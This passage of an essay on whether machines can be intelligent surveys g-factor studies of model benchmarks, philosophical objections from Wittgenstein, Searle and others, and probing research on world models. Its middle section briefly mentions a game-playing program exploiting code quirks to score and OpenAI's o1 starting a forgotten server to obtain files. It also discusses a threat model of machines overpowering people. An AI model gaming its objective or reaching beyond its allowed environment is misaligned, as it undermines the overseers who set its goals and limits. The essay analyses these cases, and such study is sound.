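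The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, points to physical and social intelligence. Handling an unfamiliar object or working out why a friend has gone quiet takes skills that written tests barely measure. A machine could get the top score on every written test and still be unable to do much of what people use their minds for.

Both make a good case for testing more things. Trade-offs between abilities are less of an obstacle to ranking than they seem, because they apply to a single design with fixed resources. A car designer has to give up some speed to get more luggage space, but a new car can still be both faster and roomier than an old one.

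### The common factor

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others too, as the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. If mental abilities mostly conflicted, these people would tend to do badly on the other tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between different tests at 0.45 to 0.50 in people, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

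Correlations like these let a single number summarise a lot. If *n* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the best single summary accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n* of the variation in scores. For ten tests correlating at 0.5, that is 55%, compared with 10% if they were unrelated. In practice, the common factor, which psychologists call *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reviews the evidence about what *g* is. Estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95 and predict education, job performance and health. Spearman attributed *g* to a kind of mental energy. In one rival account, each test draws on many small processes, and any two tests share some of them. In another, abilities help each other grow. Ranking by *g* is possible without settling which account is right, but it leaves out about half of the variation.

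AI models show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The correlations were weaker, averaging 0.56, in an earlier study of 29 models described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

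These tests may be too alike. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, and they avoided calling their factor "intelligence" partly because models' scores may reflect what they have already learned. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Benchmark correlations* a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind.

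A second worry is that benchmark scores may correlate only because newer models are better at nearly everything, just as shoe size would correlate with arithmetic in a group of children aged five to fifteen. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* checks for this with 19 models and five benchmarks. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and for 77% after subtracting the general improvement over time. Among models released close together, the share fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months, which the paper attributes to developers starting to specialise. There were only seven models in each period, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

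The paper also looks for conflicts between abilities in the variation left after removing the common factor. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, so it is not good evidence of a trade-off. If we measure five scores relative to their own average, they can't all be above it at once, and the correlations between them will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. Models that did unusually well at graduate-level science for their overall level tended to do unusually badly at school arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise finds a second, less dominant dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude.

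There is good evidence that people can be roughly ranked by intelligence, and that models can too, but neither ranking puts people and models on a common scale. GPT-5 scored full marks for reading and writing and zero for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

### Better on any weighting

A person and a machine can be ranked without a common factor if one of them is better at everything on the list. In the toy case, a third agent that earned 0.6 of the reward in each environment would beat the generalist on every computer, because 0.6 times the total weight is always more than 0.5 times that total. Similarly, a machine that did better than people at exploring, exploiting, caring, handling objects and understanding friends would outrank them however Gopnik, Mitchell or anyone else weighted those abilities.

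Even when neither agent wins in every environment, one can often tell how much their ranking depends on the weights. The specialist beats the generalist only if environment C has more than half the total weight. Two people who agree that C has less than half will therefore rank the agents the same way, even if they disagree about its exact weight.

Today's models don't outperform people at every ability, as GPT-5's memory score shows, so whether they are "more intelligent" overall still depends on how much weight each ability is given. For the argument about machines taking control, the comparison should cover the abilities that help in gaining or keeping control, such as planning, persuasion, engineering and research. A machine could surpass people at all of these and still lack other human abilities, such as a sense of smell.

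### People as a group

An article in The Conversation in February 2026 argues that measuring machines against individual people is a category error, because human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective". Scientists, for example, depend on shared language, methods and institutions, and groups can outperform their best members. The article adds that AI systems work in isolation and learn from a narrow slice of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten languages.

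This is a good reason to use a higher standard. Outperforming any one mathematician is much easier than outperforming the whole profession, with its journals and centuries of accumulated results. But groups can be ranked too, and a research institute can outperform a lone researcher at the same task. The whole profession had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Claude had learned from the profession's writings, as had every mathematician who tried and failed.

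Machines do not have to work alone either, as Turing saw. Copies of a language model can exchange text as easily as people can, so the proper comparison may be between a group of people and a group of machines. Whether humanity's collective power would protect it from a group of machines is a separate question from which group is more intelligent.

### Order without distance

Ranking things is easier than measuring how far apart they are. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not 50% better.

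Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI chose a scale with convenient values, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as a day at 23°C isn't 15% hotter than a day at 20°C. The size of the gap also depends on the S-shaped curve that the index assumes when it turns benchmark scores into capability. Before any rescaling, going from 50% to 88% on a typical benchmark counts as twice the improvement of going from 27% to 50%. A different curve could change the distances between models while keeping them in much the same order.

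To call machines "more intelligent than people", we only need to rank the two. To call them "ten times as intelligent" or say they are "improving faster every year", we also need to measure the size of the differences, so we have to choose something to count, such as hours of work saved or games won. But a machine that wins ten times as many chess games may be only slightly better at chess.

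## Whether calling a machine intelligent misuses the word

Some philosophers deny that a machine is the kind of thing that can have intelligence. They think "How intelligent is this machine?" has no answer, just like "What colour is the number 3?" If they are right, scoring a machine's intelligence makes no sense, "a machine more intelligent than people" is meaningless, and nobody needs evidence to reject an argument that depends on that phrase.

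### Thinking as something living creatures do

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared asking whether a machine can think to asking whether the number 3 has a colour. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in Cambridge in the 1930s, he wrote that the trouble with the question is that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems nonsensical, not that nobody knows of a machine that could do the job. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he wrote that we say only "of a human being and what is like one that it thinks". He meant this as a remark about how the word is used and denied that it was an empirical finding.

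He argues from how people learn such words. A child falls over and cries, and adults teach it to say that it hurts. The word gets its sense from a pattern of injury, crying and comfort. Wittgenstein asked his readers to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, which seems absurd, and then to look at a wriggling fly, where pain seems possible. "Thinking" also belongs to a pattern, in which people hesitate, get bored, want to know the answer and feel foolish when they get it wrong. A language model reproduces the written part of this pattern because engineers trained it on what people wrote. On this view, no improvement in its performance could supply the rest. Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* quotes the philosopher Stuart Shanker making the same point about consciousness. Shanker claims that the concept cannot apply to computers, rather than that they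 lack consciousness.

Gilbert Ryle called this kind of error a "category mistake". In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. Ryle thought people make the same mistake when they take the mind to be a hidden thing behind intelligent behaviour. If acting intelligently required first consulting an inner plan, then consulting that plan intelligently would require another plan, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that intelligence is a way of acting. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark shows it by testing his footing, saving his strength and staying ready for trouble, whether or not he recites rules to himself.

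Ryle's account is less useful to critics of AI than his phrase. If intelligence is not a hidden thing, critics can't object that a machine lacks it inside, and the only way to tell whether a machine is intelligent is to watch how it acts. GPT-6 Astra has to work out the controls of an unfamiliar game by trying them, which is a little like testing one's footing. But nothing bad happens to Astra if it fails, and a follower of Wittgenstein would say this difference is the one that matters.

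P. M. S. Hacker, a leading interpreter of Wittgenstein, objects to describing part of a creature in terms that apply only to the whole. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), he and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett criticised colleagues who write that the brain "decides" or "believes". A person needs a brain to decide anything, but the person decides, not the brain, just as the car wins a race, not the engine. Nyiri notes that Anthony Kenny had already complained about people who apply such words to brains and "electrical systems". If even a human brain does not think, there seems to be little reason to say that a program loosely modelled on one does.

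This mistake is easy to fix, though, by applying the word to the whole agent instead of the language model inside it. Hacker would still refuse to call the agent intelligent, since it is not an animal, but that objection rests on Wittgenstein's point about living creatures and no longer on the distinction between parts and wholes.

### Machines without concerns of their own

The philosopher Alva Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, argues that computers don't do anything, not even compute. People use them to compute. In his view, thought comes from irritation. Something is always bothering a living creature, and otherwise it would have no goals, games or language. People also struggle with their own activities. Pianists have to adapt their bodies to an instrument of about 12,000 pieces, and they make music partly by fighting it. Speakers argue about what words mean and change the language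 as they do so. Noë says computers only make moves in games that people have set up.

He also accuses Turing of misleadingly replacing speech, which is bodily and improvised, with typed messages, and games as people play them with tidy systems of rules and scores. Thinking of chess as a set of legal moves, for example, leaves out experiences such as a child being sick with nerves before a match.

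This is a fair criticism of the imitation game, which leaves out most of life. But Noë's claims that computers make no new games and invent no new language could be false, so they must be meaningful. Astra already invents shorthand while playing, though Noë could reply that Astra doesn't care whether the shorthand works. Noë argues for much of his essay that machines lack something people have. That is a reason to conclude that machines don't think, but it assumes that it makes sense to ask whether they do.

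Tallis says in *The Fantasy of Conscious Machines* that talk of artificial intelligence is neither intelligent nor intelligible. He wrote the column after a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had shown signs of sentience. Elsewhere he has compared computers to clocks, which help people tell the time but do not tell it themselves. He is right about clocks, but a machine can do harm without understanding what it does, as a clock wired to a bomb will set it off at noon even if nobody is there to read it.

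### The Vatican's note

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Pope Francis approved, makes a religious version of the objection. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships, moral sense and openness to truth, while in AI research the word refers only to performance on tasks. The note therefore credits AI with "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think", and recommends regarding AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. A footnote adds that even a future AGI that seemed truly intelligent would still be merely "functional".

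With that footnote, no evidence could count against the position, because the Vatican could describe anything a machine did as functional. The position therefore cannot help anyone predict what machines will do.

The Vatican also has a moral reason for not wanting machines called intelligent. It fears that if people treat human and machine intelligence as equivalent, they will come to value each other for the work they can do, and an unborn child or an unconscious patient can do no work. It holds that human dignity does not depend on abilities. But if so, a machine with greater abilities would not threaten anyone's dignity, whatever people called it.

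Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV’s Magnifica Humanitas* explains that an encyclical carries more weight than a note. According to the extract in National Herald's *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", yet often surpass it in speed and computational capacity. It is hard to see how anything could surpass human intelligence in a respect in which the two were not comparable.

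### Words that change with their objects

When Turing published his first paper on computation in 1936, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. The word later moved to machines, and hardly anyone except Noë thinks this was a confusion. In 1950 Turing predicted a similar change in the use of "thinking", so that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

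Wittgenstein told his readers to look at the word "think" as a tool, and Nyiri points out that people can find new applications for a tool. In a paper first presented in 1988, Nyiri thought that the meaning of such words would probably shift if computers came to do things that take intelligence when people do them, and if people also changed how they behave towards computers. He saw early signs of this in the work of Sherry Turkle, who studied children growing up with computers in the early 1980s. The older children had already settled on the view that computers "think" but do not "feel".

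Hilary Putnam went further in a 1964 paper on robots. He argued that whether a robot is conscious calls for a decision and not a discovery, because people have to decide whether to treat robots as members of their linguistic community. Putnam was then the best-known defender of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything with a state that does the same job has that mental state. He later gave up functionalism, but his point about decisions doesn't depend on it.

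Turing may have been closer to Wittgenstein than most people assume. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, argues that the two were learning from each other, although Turing is usually described as a mechanist who clashed with the humanist Wittgenstein at the latter's 1939 lectures on mathematics. Turing's 1936 analysis starts from a person who follows a rule step by step without thinking about it, and Wittgenstein later remarked that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate". They met in Cambridge in the summer of 1937, and Turing acknowledged that some of his ideas came from their conversations. On Floyd's reading, Turing was interested in how people use words in a shared life and was not reducing the mind to a mechanism. Even Noë credits him with noticing that people take it for granted, without proof, that their friends can think, and they might come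 to do the same with machines.

Ray Monk, Wittgenstein's biographer, responded to Floyd's case in a 2017 lecture and was not convinced. The meetings and remarks from the 1930s are about logic, so they are only indirect evidence of what Turing meant in 1950. But if Floyd is right, Turing could have accepted Wittgenstein's remark in full and expected more machines to count as "like" a human being.

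Changing how people use a word does not change the things it describes. Whales would still have lungs if people went back to calling them fish. A critic can say that "intelligent" now has two meanings, as "bank" does, and that it is a mistake to reason from one to the other.

### Submarines and chess computers

In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers don't say that submarines swim, while Russian speakers use the same verb for ships and swimmers, but the choice of verb doesn't change what a submarine can do to a ship. Dijkstra disliked it when programmers talked about their programs as if they were people, and he was not arguing that machines should be called intelligent.

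Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thought there was often a good practical reason to talk that way. Someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move from the electrical state of its circuits or from its program, but both are far too complicated. Dennett argued that the player's best chance is to assume that the computer has information about the board and wants to win, and then work out the best move for it. He called this the intentional stance. A player who refused on principle to adopt it, to avoid misusing words, would lose many games. Nyiri quotes Dennett's view that adopting the stance is a pragmatic decision, neither right nor wrong in itself.

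The stance can seem too easy to apply. Frasca-Spada recalls in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing, because anyone who knows how it is built can already predict what it will do. But people who refuse to ascribe information and goals to a strong chess program lose their only workable way of predicting what it will do. This does not prove that the program has a mind, but it makes the description hard to dismiss as a mere misuse of words.

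### Cappelen and Dever's defence

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply much more boldly that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans. They start from the everyday observation that it understands questions and answers them, for example by naming the capital of France. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. On their account, answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals. Each step seems modest, but together they imply that ChatGPT has a full mind, though the argument leaves out consciousness.

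Cappelen and Dever answer the objection that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" by pointing out that Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he was just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is made of linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. A description of how a language model works can be accurate without ruling out that the model also knows things.

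The book addresses misuse most directly through a set of tests for whether people are speaking loosely. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back at once if a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry. Someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will, if challenged, insist that it did and describe the directions. People can also say "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude", which would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for Claude. They are also unlikely to be pretending. Children at a make-believe tea party know that the leaves aren't cups, and they eventually stop, while people who use chatbots don't think they are pretending and never seem to stop.

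Cappelen and Dever invented these conversations rather than collecting them in a survey, though most readers will probably find them realistic. The conversations show that people mean what they say, but people can sincerely say false things. The tests are still quite strong against the charge of misuse. Followers of Wittgenstein hold that the meaning of a word depends on how people use it. If competent speakers apply "answered" to chatbots and stand by it when challenged, a follower of Wittgenstein has little basis for telling them that they are misusing the word.

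The argument that ChatGPT has goals because it answers questions is weaker, because a critic can reverse it. Noë could agree that whatever answers questions has goals, add that computers have no goals, and conclude that they never answer anything. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether one is surer that ChatGPT answers questions or that it has no goals. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Philosophers are unlikely to settle these soon. A separate question is whether correct answers show any understanding, which John Searle denied in his "Chinese room" argument.

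### The argument without the word

When people hear that a woman is intelligent, they expect her to cope with unfamiliar problems and notice when a plan is failing. They also assume that she wants things and hold her responsible for what she does. Some of these expectations might be right for a machine and others wrong, but calling it intelligent makes it easy to assume them all. To check how much the argument about machines taking control depends on this, one can rewrite it without the word "intelligence".

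A suitable replacement is "ability to bring about chosen outcomes across many domains", which is close to some definitions that AI researchers have used. Frasca-Spada quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1976 measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the difficulties of its environment. She likes how down-to-earth such definitions are, but notes that they apply to plants and seem to leave out whatever produced Shakespeare's sonnets. Those are problems for a definition of intelligence, but they don't matter here because the phrase replaces the word rather than defining it.

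The person running the test can choose the outcome, so the word "chosen" does not imply that the machine has a mind. She names an outcome, such as recovering a lost file, and compares how often it happens with and without the machine. If the file turns up in 5 of 100 trials without the machine and in 90 of 100 with it, the machine has raised the chance by 85 percentage points. She then repeats the test with different outcomes, because a storm can wreck a harbour but can't be directed to do anything else, and a thermostat can only produce temperatures within its range. A machine has the ability to the extent that it succeeds at whatever she names, even if nothing in it thinks.

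The four claims then become:

- A machine can bring about chosen outcomes across many domains.
- A machine can become better at this than people.
- A machine that is better at this than people would be able to overpower them.
- It would do so.

The first claim still holds, and the conceptual objection no longer applies to it. OpenAI's o1 started a server that its testers had forgotten and got the files they had asked for. Noë could accept this without changing his essay, since he denies only that the machine was doing anything of its own. People can still disagree about how many domains a machine has to cover, but they can settle that by testing the machine.

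The second claim also survives rewriting and becomes clearer. Anyone who makes it now has to say which outcomes they mean, how much time and money each side gets, and whether the people may work together. The claim has been true of winning at chess for decades, but the San Francisco shop that lost $62,000 is evidence against it when the task is running a shop. It also no longer implies a ladder with flies at the bottom, people near the top and room for machines above them.

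The third claim, "The more intelligent side wins," loses much of its appeal when rewritten. The original wording sounds right partly because people dominate other animals, and Frasca-Spada suggests that this history is one reason the prospect of a more intelligent machine frightens people. The rewritten claim is again true by definition if the listed outcomes include defeating people who resist. Otherwise, someone has to show how achieving those outcomes would give a machine control over people.

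The fourth claim is weakened the most. People who imagine that a very intelligent machine would naturally want to rule, or that it would be too wise to harm anyone, are thinking of intelligent people. Bostrom argued that a machine's ability doesn't determine its goals, and the objection that machines want nothing applies here. Even when a person chooses the outcome, the machine may reach it in a way nobody intended. Frasca-Spada describes a program that had to score points in the video game *Q\*bert*. It made moves that looked random to experts and scored highly by exploiting quirks in the game's code. She calls this a "mindless" caricature of intelligence, but the program did achieve the goal it was given.

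Some questions do need the original word, or something like it. Whether a machine could deserve blame, or whether people could owe it anything, depends on what kind of thing it is and not only on what it can do. The Vatican insists that only people are moral agents, so responsibility for what AI does stays with those who make and use it. Although the Vatican denies that any machine can think, it warns in the same note that people may become less able to control AI systems as the systems get better at learning independently. It also says that the danger some researchers call existential "demands serious attention", though it considers misuse by malicious people more pressing.

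## Whether correct output shows understanding

A teacher can change the numbers in a problem to check whether a pupil understands fractions or has only memorised the answers. Some philosophers and linguists argue that this method can't work for machines, because a machine could answer every question correctly and still understand nothing.

### Searle's room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Some people in the field concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that it did not.

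Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People hand him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by shape alone. Then they hand him a third batch, with rules for choosing which symbols to give back. Unknown to him, they call the second batch a "story", the third "questions" and the symbols he returns "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and from outside they look as good as the answers he gives to questions about English stories. But he understands the English and none of the Chinese.

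In the Chinese case, Searle does everything that a computer running the program does. If running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese. He doesn't, so running the program isn't enough. He sums this up by saying that a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (a connection between the symbols and what they stand for).

*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Searle's target is functionalism. Searle denied only that anything could understand just by running the right program. He called brains machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

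Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, Searle argued, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Someone might say that his head contains a second system that does. Searle replied that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

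This answer is not decisive, because the man's own reports conflict. If people ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no. If they ask in Chinese, he writes symbols that mean yes. Searle trusts the English answer, but his critics can ask why it should cover everything going on in the man's head. Searle can fairly reply that their only reason for believing in a second system that understands is its correct output, and the dispute is about whether correct output is enough. So the thought experiment shows that good answers don't prove understanding, without showing that understanding is absent.

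The picture of a man with a rulebook also makes the process seem simpler than it would be. If the man were working through a model that uses 500 billion weights for each word, at one multiplication per second, he would need almost 16,000 years to produce one word. Searle could reply that speed makes no difference in principle, but people have no experience of anything like this process, so their feeling that it could not involve understanding deserves less trust.

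Another reply, from Yale, was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle pointed out that this concedes that handling symbols alone is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and returning others that move the legs, without knowing that he is doing either. The critics at Berkeley could object again that the man is only one part of the robot. The concession also matters little if the question is what machines can do, since they can be built with cameras and limbs.

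Searle also considered a program that copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man doing the program's job by turning valves on a set of water pipes, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that the pipes copy the pattern of the signals but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He didn't say how to detect that power from outside. He accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person, people would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind until they learned that it was running a program. So the understanding that Searle thinks machines lack need not affect what they do.

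### A table of every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a simpler machine. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts with it and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three lines so far and again types the next one, and so on.

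Block said this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Unlike Searle, Block did not deny that a program could be intelligent. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he wrote, its intelligence would be its own. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

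The table would be enormous. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and he supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. The table needs a reply for every possible series of remarks by the judge:

| Remarks by the judge | Replies needed for the last remark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 |
| 2 | 10^30 |
| 5 | 10^75 |
| 6 | 10^90 |

A lookup table covering every possible conversation of six remarks, or 120 typed words, would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) allowed remarks of up to 500 characters and estimated 3.3 × 10^367 possibilities for a single turn. A table for fifty turns would then need more than 10^18,000 entries.

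None of this affects Block's point about the concept of intelligence. If "intelligent" meant "able to give sensible replies", an unintelligent machine that gave sensible replies would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Block can describe such a machine without contradicting himself, so the word must mean something else, even if nobody could build the machine.

Size does help us work out what real systems are doing. On Block's figures, the judge has 2,000 possible first remarks for every weight in a model with 500 billion weights, so the model can't be storing a separate reply to each. It has to use the same weights for many different remarks, which works only if it exploits patterns that the remarks share. The arithmetic doesn't show whether these patterns are deep or superficial.

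McDermott also doubted that the table would be as stupid as Block thought. Engineers could write a program that simulates a mind, then have a second program work out all the first program's replies in advance and store them in a table. He regarded the table as an optimised version of the first program, with the same intelligence and a shorter life. This seems wrong, because a printed multiplication table doesn't multiply. Any thinking would have happened while the second program was filling in the table.

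The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table in February 2026, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Four researchers had argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived. Part of their argument was that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour and should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replied that what we can infer from behaviour depends on what else we know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a fruit grew on a plant. But if the shopper learned that many people had spent years making convincing fakes, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers have likewise built AI to produce the kind of output people produce, so the output is weaker evidence of intelligence than it would be from a person.

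That is a strong argument for caution. Maudlin went further and said language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the visible universe. He assumes that the models are unintelligent. We can call the table unintelligent because we know exactly how it works, but we have to look inside a language model to find out how it works, and we can do so.

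### Form and meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They call the marks or sounds of language its "form", and define "meaning" as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker is trying to communicate. Understanding a sentence, on their account, is working out that intention from the form. A system trained only to predict text is given the sentences but not the intentions, so they argue that it has no way to learn how the two are related.

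In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies without ever seeing the things the messages are about. Later it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, its reply of "Cool idea, great job!" is convincing enough. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

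A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. On this view, a language model strings together bits of language according to how likely they are to occur together, and readers supply the meaning.

Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller had argued that to keep producing plausible replies from text alone, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of remarks and replies, because people always have new things to say. But a model far too small to store a reply to every remark can still answer new ones by using patterns in the text, without understanding them in Bender and Koller's sense.

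Those patterns also contain a lot of information about the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that a language model doesn't understand as a human speaker does, but argues that ordinary text differs from random marks because people produced it while dealing with real things. Someone who had never seen France could work out roughly where its towns are from enough train timetables. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes how divided researchers are about this. Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. But Anders Søgaard argues that a system can probably learn what words refer to from text alone, because the patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages.

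Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. They accept that photographs or other evidence about the world could help a system learn meaning, and developers now train many models on images and on people's ratings of their answers. Programming is an even clearer case, because they define the meaning of a computer program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, and an agent that runs its own code gets examples of that relation.

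The parrot comparison has a similar problem. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that, unlike parrots, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, gain information from their own words. The paper still accepts the comparison as a description of the models' loose connection to truth.

### Looking inside a model

The best-known experiment on what a network can learn from prediction used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, such as "C4", without the rules or a picture of the board. In games it had not seen,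 its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

To check whether the model had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move. There are four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a "probe", to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they used an untrained model. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. So Li and colleagues changed the internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour. The model's next prediction tended to change to moves that were legal on the altered board,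 so the model was using its record of the board to choose moves.

Simple probes, which only add up weighted numbers, had failed on more than 20% of squares, so the more complicated probe may have been working out part of the board layout itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) resolved this doubt by showing that the model labels discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Simple probes worked once researchers looked for those labels, and researchers could control the model's moves with simple arithmetic on its internal numbers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

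This is good evidence against the idea that predicting text can teach a system only which words tend to follow which. It doesn't refute Searle, who could keep a record of the board in his room without knowing that it was a board. Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn hidden structure, so they could say that the board is a structure hidden in the lists of moves and deny that it is meaning. Othello is also an unusually easy case because the moves determine the board completely, whereas text about the real world is full of gaps and mistakes.

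Models have also used shortcuts on other tests. Bender and Koller describe two examples from 2019 involving BERT, a Google language model. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated. It had been relying on words that happened to occur with the right answers. In the other test, BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and it relied on how many words they shared. "The lawyer who met the judge resigned" contains the words "the judge resigned", but it doesn't imply that the judge resigned. BERT did significantly worse than chance on questions designed to make this shortcut fail. BERT is old and small by current standards, but these results show why a high score on one set of questions is not enough to establish understanding.

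In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead by having them complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", a model has to have already selected "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if something inside the model represents the later word, helps cause the model to write it and shapes the words leading up to it. A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" early on, but that doesn't count as planning because the model would write "is" anyway.

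In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the smallest models always wrote "a", and only the model with 14 billion weights reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, as before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen broke the models' activity into parts that they could interpret and found some that stood for "accountant". Switching these parts off made the models less likely to write "an". When a model had got the article wrong, making these parts five times as strong often helped, while strengthening random parts did not. Models too small to do the task reliably sometimes had the right information but failed to use it. In a similar test, such models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

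The models planned much less when they wrote poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, but they seldom chose the earlier words to prepare for it. A 2025 Anthropic study had found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line about hunger that led up to it. When the researchers changed the planned word, the words before it changed too.

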